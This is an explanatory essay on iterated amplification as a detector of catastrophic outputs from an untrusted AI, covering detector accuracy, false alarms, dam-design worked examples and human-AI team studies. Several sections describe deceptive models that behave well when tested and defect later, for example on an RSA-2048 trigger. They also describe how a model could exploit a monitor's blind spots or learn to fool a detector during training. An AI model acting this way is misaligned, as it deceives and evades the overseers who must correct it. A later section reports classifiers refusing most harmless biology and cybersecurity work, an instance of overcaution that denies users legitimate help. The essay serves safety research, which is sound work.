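# Iterated amplification as a detector of catastrophic AI outputs

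## What a catastrophe detector is, and why a human judge is not enough

A catastrophe detector is a procedure that judges whether acting on an AI system's output would cause harm so bad that it must not happen even once. Once an AI system is capable enough, no unaided person can make that judgment reliably. Iterated amplification is a proposed way of building a capable judge out of weaker parts. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a trusted AI, a new model learns to reproduce the team's answers, and that model becomes the assistant in a stronger team. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the main ideas behind both catastrophe detectors and iterated amplification from 2016 on.

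ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, which receives a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). Its users want help with all sorts of projects, but they never want it to suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as creating a doomsday device. The detector, C, takes the suggested action and returns 1 if it would lead to such harm and 0 otherwise. C may also need x, because closing a dam's spillway gates is routine in a drought but deadly in a flood.

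M, the *examined model*, is capable but untrusted, because nobody has established that it will not mislead its users. The *overseer* gives C's verdict and may be a person, an AI or a team of both. Any AI on the overseer's side should be a *trusted model*, meaning that its developers have grounds to believe it will not deliberately deceive them. In practice, this is usually a model weaker than M. A *miss* is a catastrophic output that C passes as safe, and a *false alarm* is a harmless output that C flags.

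ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. In ARC's view, destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano had set a lower threshold in 2016, when his example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits someone. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe therefore depends less on how much damage it does than on whether the people responsible for the system refuse to accept it at any frequency. Their choice greatly affects how hard the overseer's job is, because recognising a car crash in a recording takes no expertise, whereas recognising that a chemical process or a piece of control software will eventually cause large-scale harm requires a forecast.

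Developers use C before deployment, when they train M against its verdicts and estimate how often M would trigger it. ARC doesn't rely on C to check every suggestion before anyone acts on it because it assumes this would take too many resources. ARC adds that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe action to fall back on.

### An oracle for training time only

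Christiano's 2016 model of learning with catastrophes gives the problem a general form. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can ask an oracle whether any given transcript is catastrophic. Christiano's example of an oracle is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript. Once the agent is acting in the real world, the developers cannot consult the oracle, because there is no time to wait for the analyst. If any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the attempt has failed.

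Machine learning systems usually improve by learning from their mistakes, but in this setting even one real mistake is unacceptable. Without strong statistical assumptions, a system's clean record also does not guarantee that it will avoid catastrophes in the future. The oracle helps because it can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that never happened. Developers can invent a situation, see what the agent would do in it, and ask the oracle for a verdict before the agent acts in the real world. A catastrophe in an invented situation does no harm, and developers can use it as a training example.

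The measures of success are the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs. Christiano asks the agent to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. This goal assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. Because of this assumption, the oracle cannot just look for terrible outcomes.

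Christiano wants the oracle to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. The second condition is needed because training uses invented situations. Someone who can write any observations could give the engineering assistant flawlessly forged laboratory results showing that a lethal gas is harmless, then ask it to design a release valve for the gas. Any competent engineer would be fooled. If such transcripts counted as catastrophic, the agent would be trained to meet a standard that no policy could meet. But the condition also excuses some failures, so whoever applies it must judge how strange a situation has to be before the agent is no longer at fault.

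Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, showed in a comment on the model that assuming a safe policy exists is a strong assumption. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer program can do, and the oracle judges only what the agent observes. For any observation the oracle would label catastrophic, such as a camera feed of a city in ruins, some environment produces that observation whatever the agent does. Every policy fails in that environment, so no safe policy exists. The problem becomes solvable only if developers limit what the environment may do, or if the oracle also judges the agent's actions.

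Another commenter objected that Christiano's oracle already sees actions. Shah agreed, and replied that he wanted to know what would have to be true of a working oracle. He suspected that judging actions would come down to asking whether they were *knowably* going to cause something bad, which is a narrower aim than preventing every catastrophe. The narrower aim is useful because an agent that had to prevent all catastrophes would spend much of its effort foreseeing disasters and acquiring the means to stop them. A personal research note titled *low vs high stakes alignment* gives the example that an AI has not acted catastrophically if aliens come to Earth, but the detector should flag it if it contacts aliens and invites them to invade. Such a detector judges decisions, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen from M's output does not count as a miss.

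### Why the judge cannot be a person alone

For a weak AI system, the oracle can be a human. But a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. For example, the engineering assistant might produce a long design for a water-treatment plant in which every component meets its specification, but two of them interact dangerously under a rare load. A reviewer with a week to check the design would approve it on the same grounds as a harmless one.

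A human judge cannot solve this problem by refusing every output they don't understand. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The human can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could have done. A detector that approves such outputs will miss catastrophic ones, while one that refuses them will raise false alarms on the outputs that make a capable assistant worth having.

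A reviewer who fails to find the flaw in a design may still recognise it once somebody points to the two components, and an assistant that searches well is enough to help such a reviewer. The harder case is a reviewer who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one even after hearing both explained. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as the organisation's executive director, Christiano wrote that even people who are optimistic about present methods for preventing malicious behaviour typically expect them to break down when humans with untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour that someone has pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, but he guessed that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control, taken together, would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

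The phrase "untrusted advice" matters in that argument because an overseer can always ask M, or a system as capable as M, to explain the design, but can rely on the explanation only as far as the system giving it is honest. In 2016, Christiano proposed that the judge be a team of a human and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a way to learn what that system knows, a problem he called informed oversight.

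Developers who already had a trustworthy AI more capable than M would hardly need M, so they need another way to get the competence to judge it. Iterated amplification is a proposal for doing this. In the first step, *amplification*, a person facing a question too hard to answer alone divides it into subquestions, gives these to many copies of a trusted model, which may divide them again, and combines the answers. This team is slow and expensive, so in the second step, *distillation*, developers train a single fast model to reproduce its judgements. The person then works with copies of the new model, which should make a better team than the last one, and the cycle repeats until the team can judge M. The proposal assumes that a team can be more capable than each of its members, and that training can pass on the gain without also passing on something dangerous.

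### What ARC requires of a detector

ARC lists two properties that C should have. It should have a reasonable chance of catching everything in M's output that people would consider a catastrophe, and it should be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector could flag every output to get the first or flag nothing to get the second. The second property still allows C to flag whole families of harmless designs, provided that M can stay useful while avoiding them.

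In the same document, ARC wrote that it did not know how to construct a detector with these properties. By default, it pictured a single trusted model, weaker than M, examining M's suggestion, which is a simpler setup than iterated amplification. To make up for being weaker, the trusted model gets more time to think than M had, and it can question M about the function of each part of the action and look for inconsistencies in the answers, run its own experiments, and flag any part it does not understand. ARC's document does not propose replacing this single model with an amplified team. That is an inference from Christiano's work. The research note on low and high stakes draws it in one sentence, saying that a human and a trusted AI would eventually need some sort of amplification scheme.

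ARC saw two ways its default could fail. A much smarter M might know of catastrophic actions that the weaker model could not recognise, and could limit itself to those so that it appears benign. Or the weaker model might mistake certain harmless actions for catastrophic ones, much as image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a small, carefully chosen change. These false alarms could drown out the rare slips that reveal a malign system.

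ARC did not make the detector a research priority, because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating how often M triggers C than at finding a C worth estimating. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 progress post, still lists building a catastrophe detector as the first step of its alignment scheme. ARC did plan to strengthen an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would look inside M to tell whether an action looked benign because it was benign or because M had chosen it to look that way. In a later account that he described as personal, Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote that this plan was mostly on hold and that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He called the question of what to align a model *to*, which includes how to define unacceptable behaviour, the most neglected part of the agenda. There has therefore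 been little work to support the confidence that a usable detector will be found.

### Failures that can and cannot be corrected

Christiano first proposed iterated amplification to supervise ordinary performance, where an overseer's occasional errors do limited damage. He later defined this setting precisely in *Low-stakes alignment*, which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers retrain it on what happened and it adapts before anything irreversible occurs. This holds only if the AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

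The formal goal is for the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before training on new data takes effect. A proof exists for well-behaved "convex" training problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only a heuristic argument. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, then ignoring constant factors, the bound allows an average loss of 1 per decision over ten thousand decisions. That is already the maximum, so the bound gives no protection. The allowed average falls to 0.1 over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. As long as ρ is small, the average loss therefore becomes small over enough decisions. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and the bound allows the kind of loss a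 catastrophe detector is meant to prevent.

The same error by the overseer has different consequences in the two settings. Suppose the overseer rates a wasteful bridge design too highly. Once the costs become clear, somebody adds the case to the training data, and the next version of the assistant does better. If the overseer approves the design of a doomsday device, nobody can correct the mistake by retraining the assistant. Evidence that amplified teams judge well on average is evidence about the first, correctable kind of error.

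A system can cause harm even when each of its decisions is low-stakes. Christiano points out that in a world where every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things could still gradually deteriorate if humans understood none of the pieces. The research note raises the related case of a catastrophe with a hundred preconditions, each harmless by itself, and leaves open whether this is a low-stakes or a high-stakes problem. A detector that examines one output at a time could miss such a catastrophe, because it could pass every precondition.

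Researchers have used the division to make each half easier to study. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into oversight and minimising catastrophes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) worked on the second half, avoiding worst-case failures, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their organisation, Redwood Research, explained in a post, which BlueDot Impact has released as a recording, that one can study either decisions that are low-stakes but difficult to oversee or decisions that are high-stakes but easy to oversee. Neither simplification fits the engineering assistant, because its worst outputs are irreversible and are also the ones a human judge is least able to recognise.

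## How accurate the detector has to be

How accurate C needs to be depends on how developers use its verdicts. If they use C to block M's outputs as they appear, every catastrophic output it misses gets through. Developers can also use C before deployment to find out whether M produces catastrophic outputs. C can then miss almost all of them and still be useful, but it must raise hardly any false alarms.

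### Blocking outputs as they appear

Suppose C filters M's live outputs and misses 1% of the catastrophic ones. If M makes ten catastrophic attempts and C's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over a hundred attempts, it is about 63%. Keeping the risk over ten attempts to 1% requires a miss rate of about one in a thousand.

The real risk could be lower or higher, because the attempts may not be independent and M may not get to make all ten. If developers withdraw M the first time C catches it, and the attempts come one at a time rather than from many copies of M at once, they run only the 1% risk that C misses the first attempt. But if C's misses come from a blind spot that M has learned about, M can exploit it in every attempt, and the 1% miss rate doesn't apply to those attempts.

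Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. If one output in a million were catastrophic, a billion queries a day would produce a thousand catastrophic outputs, and a filter that missed 1% of them would let ten through each day.

There would be far more false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system for blocking harmful exchanges between users and a model. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which would be half a million refusals a day at a billion daily queries. Even if these included all thousand catastrophic outputs, 499 of every 500 refusals would be false alarms, so developers could hardly withdraw M at the first flag.

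ARC objected to filtering because of its cost and the possible lack of a safe fallback. The first objection has weakened for simple classifiers. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its earlier filters added 23.7% to its computing costs, while the new ones add about 1%. Much of the saving comes from a cascade, in which classifiers that need little computing screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. OpenAI, another AI company, estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. It still monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external deployment, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

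ARC's detector would cost far more to run because of its long thinking time and its own experiments. If one check costs a hundred times as much as one of M's answers, checking everything multiplies the total cost by about a hundred. A cascade, in which a cheap screen sends only 1% of outputs to C, would make C's checks cost about as much in total as M's answers. But C never sees the catastrophes that the screen misses. If the screen misses 5% of catastrophes and C misses 1% of the rest, together they miss about 6%, so the cascade saves money but is less accurate.

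Reducing the resources needed for each check does not solve the lack of a safe fallback. At OpenAI, a flag goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Pausing is a sensible default for a training run but a poor one for a dam in a rising flood, where blocking M's instruction to open the spillway gates leaves them shut.

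### Telling a deceptive model from a benign one

A *deceptive model* behaves well while it believes it is being tested so that it can misbehave later. However good it is at spotting tests, it will probably mistake one for the real world now and then and take a catastrophic action. ARC expects a benign model to do this far less often, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by chance. Developers would therefore only need to notice that M triggers C more often than a benign model would, without measuring M's risk precisely.

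Whether C can distinguish a deceptive M from a benign one depends on three probabilities. Let q be the chance, per test input, that a deceptive M acts catastrophically. Let r be the chance that C catches such an action, and f the chance that C flags a harmless output. A benign model triggers C at rate f. A deceptive one triggers it at rate q × r + (1 − q) × f, which is almost exactly q × r + f when q is small. The two rates therefore differ by about q × r, and f must be low enough for that difference to be detectable.

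If q is one in a million and r is one in a thousand, the signal is one in a billion. If f is one in a trillion, the deceptive model triggers C about a thousand times as often as the benign one, and even a very rough estimate is enough to tell them apart. If f is one in a hundred million, the benign model triggers C 10 times per billion inputs and the deceptive one 11 times. Someone who knew f exactly could in principle detect the difference, but f would be an estimate, and a 10% error would be enough to hide it.

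In warning about false alarms, ARC in effect compares f with q, the rate at which a deceptive model slips. Comparing f with q × r is stricter, by a factor of a thousand in this example, because C catches only a fraction r of the slips. Developers would also see only one true flag per billion test inputs, so they would need a way to estimate rates too small to measure by sampling.

A good filter can be useless as a detector, because even a refusal rate of 0.05% is half a million times larger than a signal of one in a billion. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, and a benign M could learn to avoid many of the outputs that are wrongly refused, but it would have to avoid nearly all of them for the filter to work as a detector. Conversely, a detector with r at one in a thousand would be useless as a filter, because it would pass 99.9% of catastrophes.

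The calculation also depends on q, which M partly controls. In a footnote, ARC describes a model that cannot tell tests from deployment and acts catastrophically at a tiny constant rate. If q is one in a hundred million, a million training inputs have a 1% chance of exposing the model, while a billion inputs in deployment would cause about ten catastrophes. An estimate of q × r could reveal this model even if it never acted catastrophically in training. The rate may also differ between testing and deployment. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, warned that rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change.

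An essay by a former ARC researcher, also called *Low Probability Estimation*, discusses a harder case that Christiano proposed. A deceptive model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored, and then stages a coup. Whoever writes the test inputs does not know the factors, and the chance of guessing them is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. With q that small, the signal disappears even if r is 1, so even a perfect C would not expose the model. According to the essay, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method, but nobody has yet proposed a solution.

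### Why a tiny catch rate may suffice but zero does not

When r is small for every catastrophe, q × r badly understates the true danger. ARC considers this tolerable because the deceptive model can still be distinguished from the benign one. But in the failure ARC feared, M limits itself to catastrophes that C can never recognise, so r is zero and there is no signal, however large q is.

The figure that matters is therefore the detector's lowest catch rate among the kinds of catastrophe M could choose, rather than its average. Suppose there are a hundred kinds, and a detector always recognises 99 of them and never recognises the last. Its average catch rate is 99%, yet a model that can identify the gap can cause the last kind every time and produce no signal. A second detector that catches every kind one time in a thousand has a far lower average, but there is no kind that it always misses.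 M does have to identify the gap to exploit it, and if it is sometimes wrong about where the gap is, it will sometimes choose a catastrophe the detector can catch.

An overseer can achieve a low but nonzero catch rate by checking at random. Suppose the water-treatment plant has a thousand components, two of which interact dangerously. The components form 499,500 pairs, so an overseer with time to examine one random pair has about two chances in a million of picking the dangerous one. M cannot know in advance which pair the overseer will examine. If the overseer would not recognise the danger even when examining the dangerous pair, r stays at zero however many pairs it checks.

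In the discussion beneath ARC's document, an ARC researcher agreed that the detector would have to be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. This minimum applies to every catastrophe, so there can't be any kind that the detector always misses. The random check on the plant would just meet this standard. But such a low catch rate makes false alarms much harder to tolerate. If q is also one in a million, the signal falls to one in a trillion, and the f of one in a trillion that was comfortably low before is now as large as the signal.

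### Training against the detector

The researcher was answering a reader who doubted that C could stay reliable when used to train M. The reader argued that if training against a monitor fails because M learns to fool the monitor, then training M to lower its estimated risk should fail the same way. The detector behind the estimate can fail even if the estimate itself is sound.

The objection has force because training lowers the product q × r, and it can do so by lowering either factor. Suppose q is one in a million and M's catastrophic actions are of two equally common kinds. C catches the first kind one time in a thousand and the second one time in a billion. Training that removes only the first kind cuts q × r by a factor of a million, but it only halves the rate of catastrophic actions. C has not changed, but its overall catch rate, which was high enough to expose M before training,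 is now far too low.

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar point about alignment tests in general. In its example, 10% of the models developers train are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of a thousand models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one from scratch, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train the model to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the example assumes that a slight change can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. The essay notes that this last estimate is a judgment about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

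Discarding models is expensive, since only 180 in a thousand pass, and a 50% chance of alignment is far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance to 90%, but developers would have to train about eleven models for each one that passes. In the essay's less favourable example, 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the chance of alignment after a pass is just 2%. A commenter added that the attempts to train an aligned model may not be independent, because alignment could be so hard that none of the developers' ideas work.

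In a reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the sharp division between the two uses. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial indicators of alignment, and that some are better used in training and others held in reserve. For a catastrophe detector, this suggests training M against one version of C and keeping another for the final test. The second version would add little if both relied on the same trusted model, because M could learn to produce catastrophic outputs that both miss.

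### The cost of flagging the unfamiliar

C misses fewer catastrophes if it flags every output it does not understand, as ARC suggested. This helps most where C is weakest, because M can no longer get a catastrophic output past C by making it incomprehensible. C then misses a catastrophe only when it wrongly judges that it understands the output.

The danger is that no useful M can pass. C can reject whole families of designs without raising f if M learns to avoid them, because f counts only the harmless outputs that M produces. An engineering assistant, for example, might stick to familiar valves and explain every choice. But if the best design for a new kind of plant relies on chemistry that C cannot follow, M must either trigger C or offer a worse design.

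Anthropic faced this trade-off between misses and false alarms with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its classifiers look for dangerous requests and outputs, mainly to stop users from misusing the model, and do not test whether it is deceptive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told customers that the safeguards were "deliberately conservative" and would sometimes catch harmless technical work.

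Outside testers saw the effect immediately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

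In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, cutting diverted queries by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unsuitable for professional biology research. In those fields, useful work can look like dangerous work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

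Anthropic could relax its rules because experts could tell which queries were harmless. An overseer weaker than M often cannot tell whether M's best work is harmless, so it can safely reduce its false alarms only by understanding more of what M produces.

The table gives rough tolerances for each use, with figures from the worked examples above.

| Use of C | Tolerable misses | Tolerable false alarms |
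|---|---|---|
| Filtering live outputs | About 0.1%, for a 1% risk over ten independent attempts | A small percentage if there is a safe fallback; almost none if blocking is itself dangerous |
| Testing M before deployment, with C kept out of training | 99.9% or more, if C has some chance of catching every catastrophe M could choose | Far below q × r, which is one in a billion in the main example |
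| Training M | No fixed figure; C must still catch the kinds of catastrophe that remain after training | Few enough that M can avoid them and stay useful; far below q × r if C also serves as the final test |

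## How one round of amplification judges an output

A person who cannot judge a long design as a whole can often judge a few pages of it, and one round of amplification relies on this. *Amp(H, A)* is the team of a human, H, and many copies of a trusted assistant, A, treated as a single system that answers questions. The detector's verdict is the team's answer to whether acting on M's output would cause a catastrophe.

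*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses almost the same notation for a scheme in which the team searches a model for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. H inspects the model there with the help of an earlier version of it. A detector for an untrusted M needs an assistant that is not a version of M, because M's developers have no reason to trust any version of it.

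*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example of how such a team works. H has twenty seconds to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A doesn't know. So H asks A how people measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and H concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. H reached the answer by combining facts that only A knew but that A could not combine itself.

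### Why the team can do more than its members

Christiano called the general task *capability amplification*. The task is to find a procedure that uses a policy A to carry out a better policy. The new policy must be at least as good as A in every situation that might arise in practice, not just better on average. A team that judged most designs more accurately than A would not qualify if it missed one kind of catastrophe that A alone would have caught.

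The procedure is allowed to be extremely inefficient. Christiano supposed that A takes one second per answer and that the team has a day. That is enough time for 86,400 calls to A in sequence, and many more if copies of A run in parallel. The team can also take in more text than any one member could read. If 625 copies of A split a 5,000-page design, each copy reads eight pages and H reads a handful of short answers. Spare copies can repeat an important calculation by a different method.

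*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, shows the same process with arithmetic. To multiply 351 by 5,019, H asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then for the sum of those two results and 5,019. A separate copy of H answers each subquestion and may ask subquestions of its own. Ought points out that if answers take real time to arrive, the whole tree of subquestions has to finish within the time allowed to the person at the top, which defeats the purpose of delegating. One remedy is to exclude waiting time from that person's limit.

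Amplification can be limited by what Christiano called an *obstruction*, a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group such that no amplified member of the lower group is as good as any member of the upper one. In his example, a person's brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every string of ones and zeros, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the string to that person at one digit per second. An hour-long procedure cannot obtain the answer for a string that takes two hours to read, however many assistants it uses. For a detector, the equivalent would be a catastrophe that nobody could recognise without knowledge that the team neither has nor can obtain in time, and the catch rate for that catastrophe would be zero.

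The idealised limit of amplification is an unbounded tree of people called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody could build HCH, but it gives amplification a definite target. Hubinger explains that if a model learned to imitate Amp(H, A) perfectly and then replaced A, and this process were repeated for ever, the result would converge on HCH.

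A commenter asked how the recursion could stop, since no copy does any work if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. Another commenter replied that Hugh can answer what he can and pass on only smaller pieces of the rest, so the recursion eventually stops. Christiano accepted that without a rule like this, the definition fits many versions of HCH. Some of them could be bad, and he would not count on a method to find a good one by itself.

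It is also unclear how much even a very large tree could do. One commenter proposed ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to put to the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was less optimistic too, because a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. Christiano had described the same difficulty in *Capability amplification*. The people in the tree would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood, and he did not know how they would.

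### A dam design in 781 questions

Suppose M has designed a spillway for a dam, along with the software that opens and closes its gates, and the documents run to 5,000 pages. The team must decide whether the design could cause a disaster. H asks five subquestions:

- Can the dam survive the largest flood it is likely to face?
- Could the control software leave the gates in the wrong position?
- Could operators open the gates by hand in time if the software failed?
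- Will the gates, motors and concrete withstand decades of use?
- Could an intruder take control of the gates?

A copy of A receives each of these questions and divides it into five more. The copies below do the same, until the questions are simple enough to settle by reading a few pages or doing one calculation. In Christiano's more elaborate versions of amplification, the copies don't have to include the whole design in every question, because messages can contain pointers to a shared memory. One copy can direct another to a passage, and any copy can run a program on the memory's contents.

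With four levels below the top, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions, or *nodes*. The 625 at the bottom are end questions, which copies of A answer directly. H divides the question at the top and combines the answers, and copies of A do the same at the 155 nodes in between. The table follows two branches from top to bottom.

| Level | Nodes | Software branch | Flood branch |
|---|---|---|---|
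| Top | 1 | Could this design cause a disaster? | Could this design cause a disaster? |
| 1 | 5 | Could the control software leave the gates in the wrong position? | Can the dam survive the largest flood it is likely to face? |
| 2 | 25 | What does the software do when its measurements are wrong? | How long would the dam last in that flood with its gates shut? |
| 3 | 125 | What water level does it calculate if one of its three sensors fails? | How much more water can the reservoir take once it is 30 metres deep? |
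| 4 | 625 | What value does the program use for a sensor that sends no signal? | What area does the reservoir cover at that depth? |

The answers then travel back up. At the bottom of the software branch, a copy of A reads the code and reports that the program treats a missing signal as a reading of zero. The copy above it combines this with the answer to another of its subquestions, that the program averages the three sensors' readings. It works out that if the water is 30 metres deep and one sensor has failed, the program calculates (30 + 30 + 0) / 3 = 20 metres. The gates open only above 28 metres, so the next copy up concludes that they would stay shut. H learns that a single failed sensor could keep the gates shut during a flood.

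In the flood branch, the copy at the bottom reports that the reservoir's surface area is 10 square kilometres. According to a neighbouring answer, the top of the dam is 2 metres above the water, so the reservoir can hold another 20 million cubic metres. The largest expected flood brings in 2,000 cubic metres a second and would fill that space in 10,000 seconds. H learns that the dam survives the flood if the gates open, and overflows in just under three hours if they don't.

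H learns from the question about operators that the nearest crew is four hours away. Sensors often fail, and plenty of dams are remote, so H might have accepted any of these answers alone. Together they show that the dam could overflow before anyone reached it, so H flags the design. H could do this only because each branch reported the detail that mattered to the others. If the software branch had returned only "minor sensor fault", H would probably have approved the design. Some dangers may also not show up in any branch.

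Working in parallel saves time but not computing. If dividing a question, combining the answers and answering an end question each take ten minutes, the tree contains about 156 hours of work. Copies working side by side finish it in 90 minutes, and H is busy for only 20 of those minutes.

### The examiner's advantages over M

The tree can also include the four advantages that ARC would give a single weak examiner: extra time, questions to M, separate experiments, and flags for anything unclear.

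The extra time comes from the size of the tree and does not require M's cooperation. The harder M worked, the larger the tree must be. If M spent 500 hours on the design, 156 hours of checking is less time than M had. A fifth level below the top would bring the team's work to about 780 hours.

Questioning M does require its cooperation. Any copy of A can question M as well as read the documents, and copies in different branches can compare M's answers. Suppose one answer is that the program ignores failed sensors, and another is that it always divides the total by three. If the program really ignored a failed sensor, it would divide by two, so at least one answer is false. This gives the team a reason to look at the code without having to understand the whole program.

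But M can refuse to answer, answer vaguely, or give a consistent false account. The team can treat a refusal as a reason to flag the output. It gets no such warning from a consistent false account, and a much more capable M may be good at constructing one. The method therefore works best when M's false answers are inconsistent.

Experiments provide evidence that does not depend on M's honesty. A copy of A can run the control software in a simulator, disconnect a sensor and watch whether the gates open. That would expose the fault even if every copy had misread the code. ARC also wanted the examiner to use experiments to look for side effects that M had not mentioned. The team can run experiments only if M has supplied software that runs and there is somewhere safe to run it. The dam has not been built, so the team can't test the software in a real flood, and a simulator reproduces only the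 conditions its makers thought to include.

M also cannot stop the team from flagging passages that the team does not understand. Any copy of A may reply that it cannot follow a passage, and the copies above can pass that reply up to H instead of guessing. H will keep rejecting M's designs unless M writes them in a form that A can follow, so M's cooperation affects how useful the team is. With 625 end questions, even an occasional mistaken flag could lead H to reject many harmless designs.

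### Measured teams of people and AI

Researchers have tested much smaller teams, in which one person judges an item with the help of one AI system. That person's role is roughly that of H at the top of the tree, so these experiments provide little evidence about the other 780 nodes, where copies of A answer one another's questions.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example from OpenAI, in which researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. They asked the programmers to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to earn high ratings.

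CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each example. It also invented bugs more often than people did. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance between real and invented bugs by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

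Reviewers who started from the critic's draft were more thorough than reviewers working alone. They were no more thorough than the critic, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. At a given rate of false claims, the team found more bugs than the critic could alone, however long its critique. Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was to remove false alarms. That is useful for a detector, but it doesn't help catch a catastrophe that the assistant has overlooked. The code samples were short, and the researchers did not investigate complex bugs spread over many lines, which could be the most dangerous ones in a dam's control software.

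A human-AI team can catch what the AI misses only if the person makes different mistakes from the AI and the team can tell whose answer to use. Researchers call the resulting gain *human-AI complementarity*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) achieved it on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people and an AI fact-checker whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI searched the web and produced 50 verdicts per sentence. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with it.

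The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, the combined score rose to 91.3%, or about 167 errors compared with about 236 for the AI alone.

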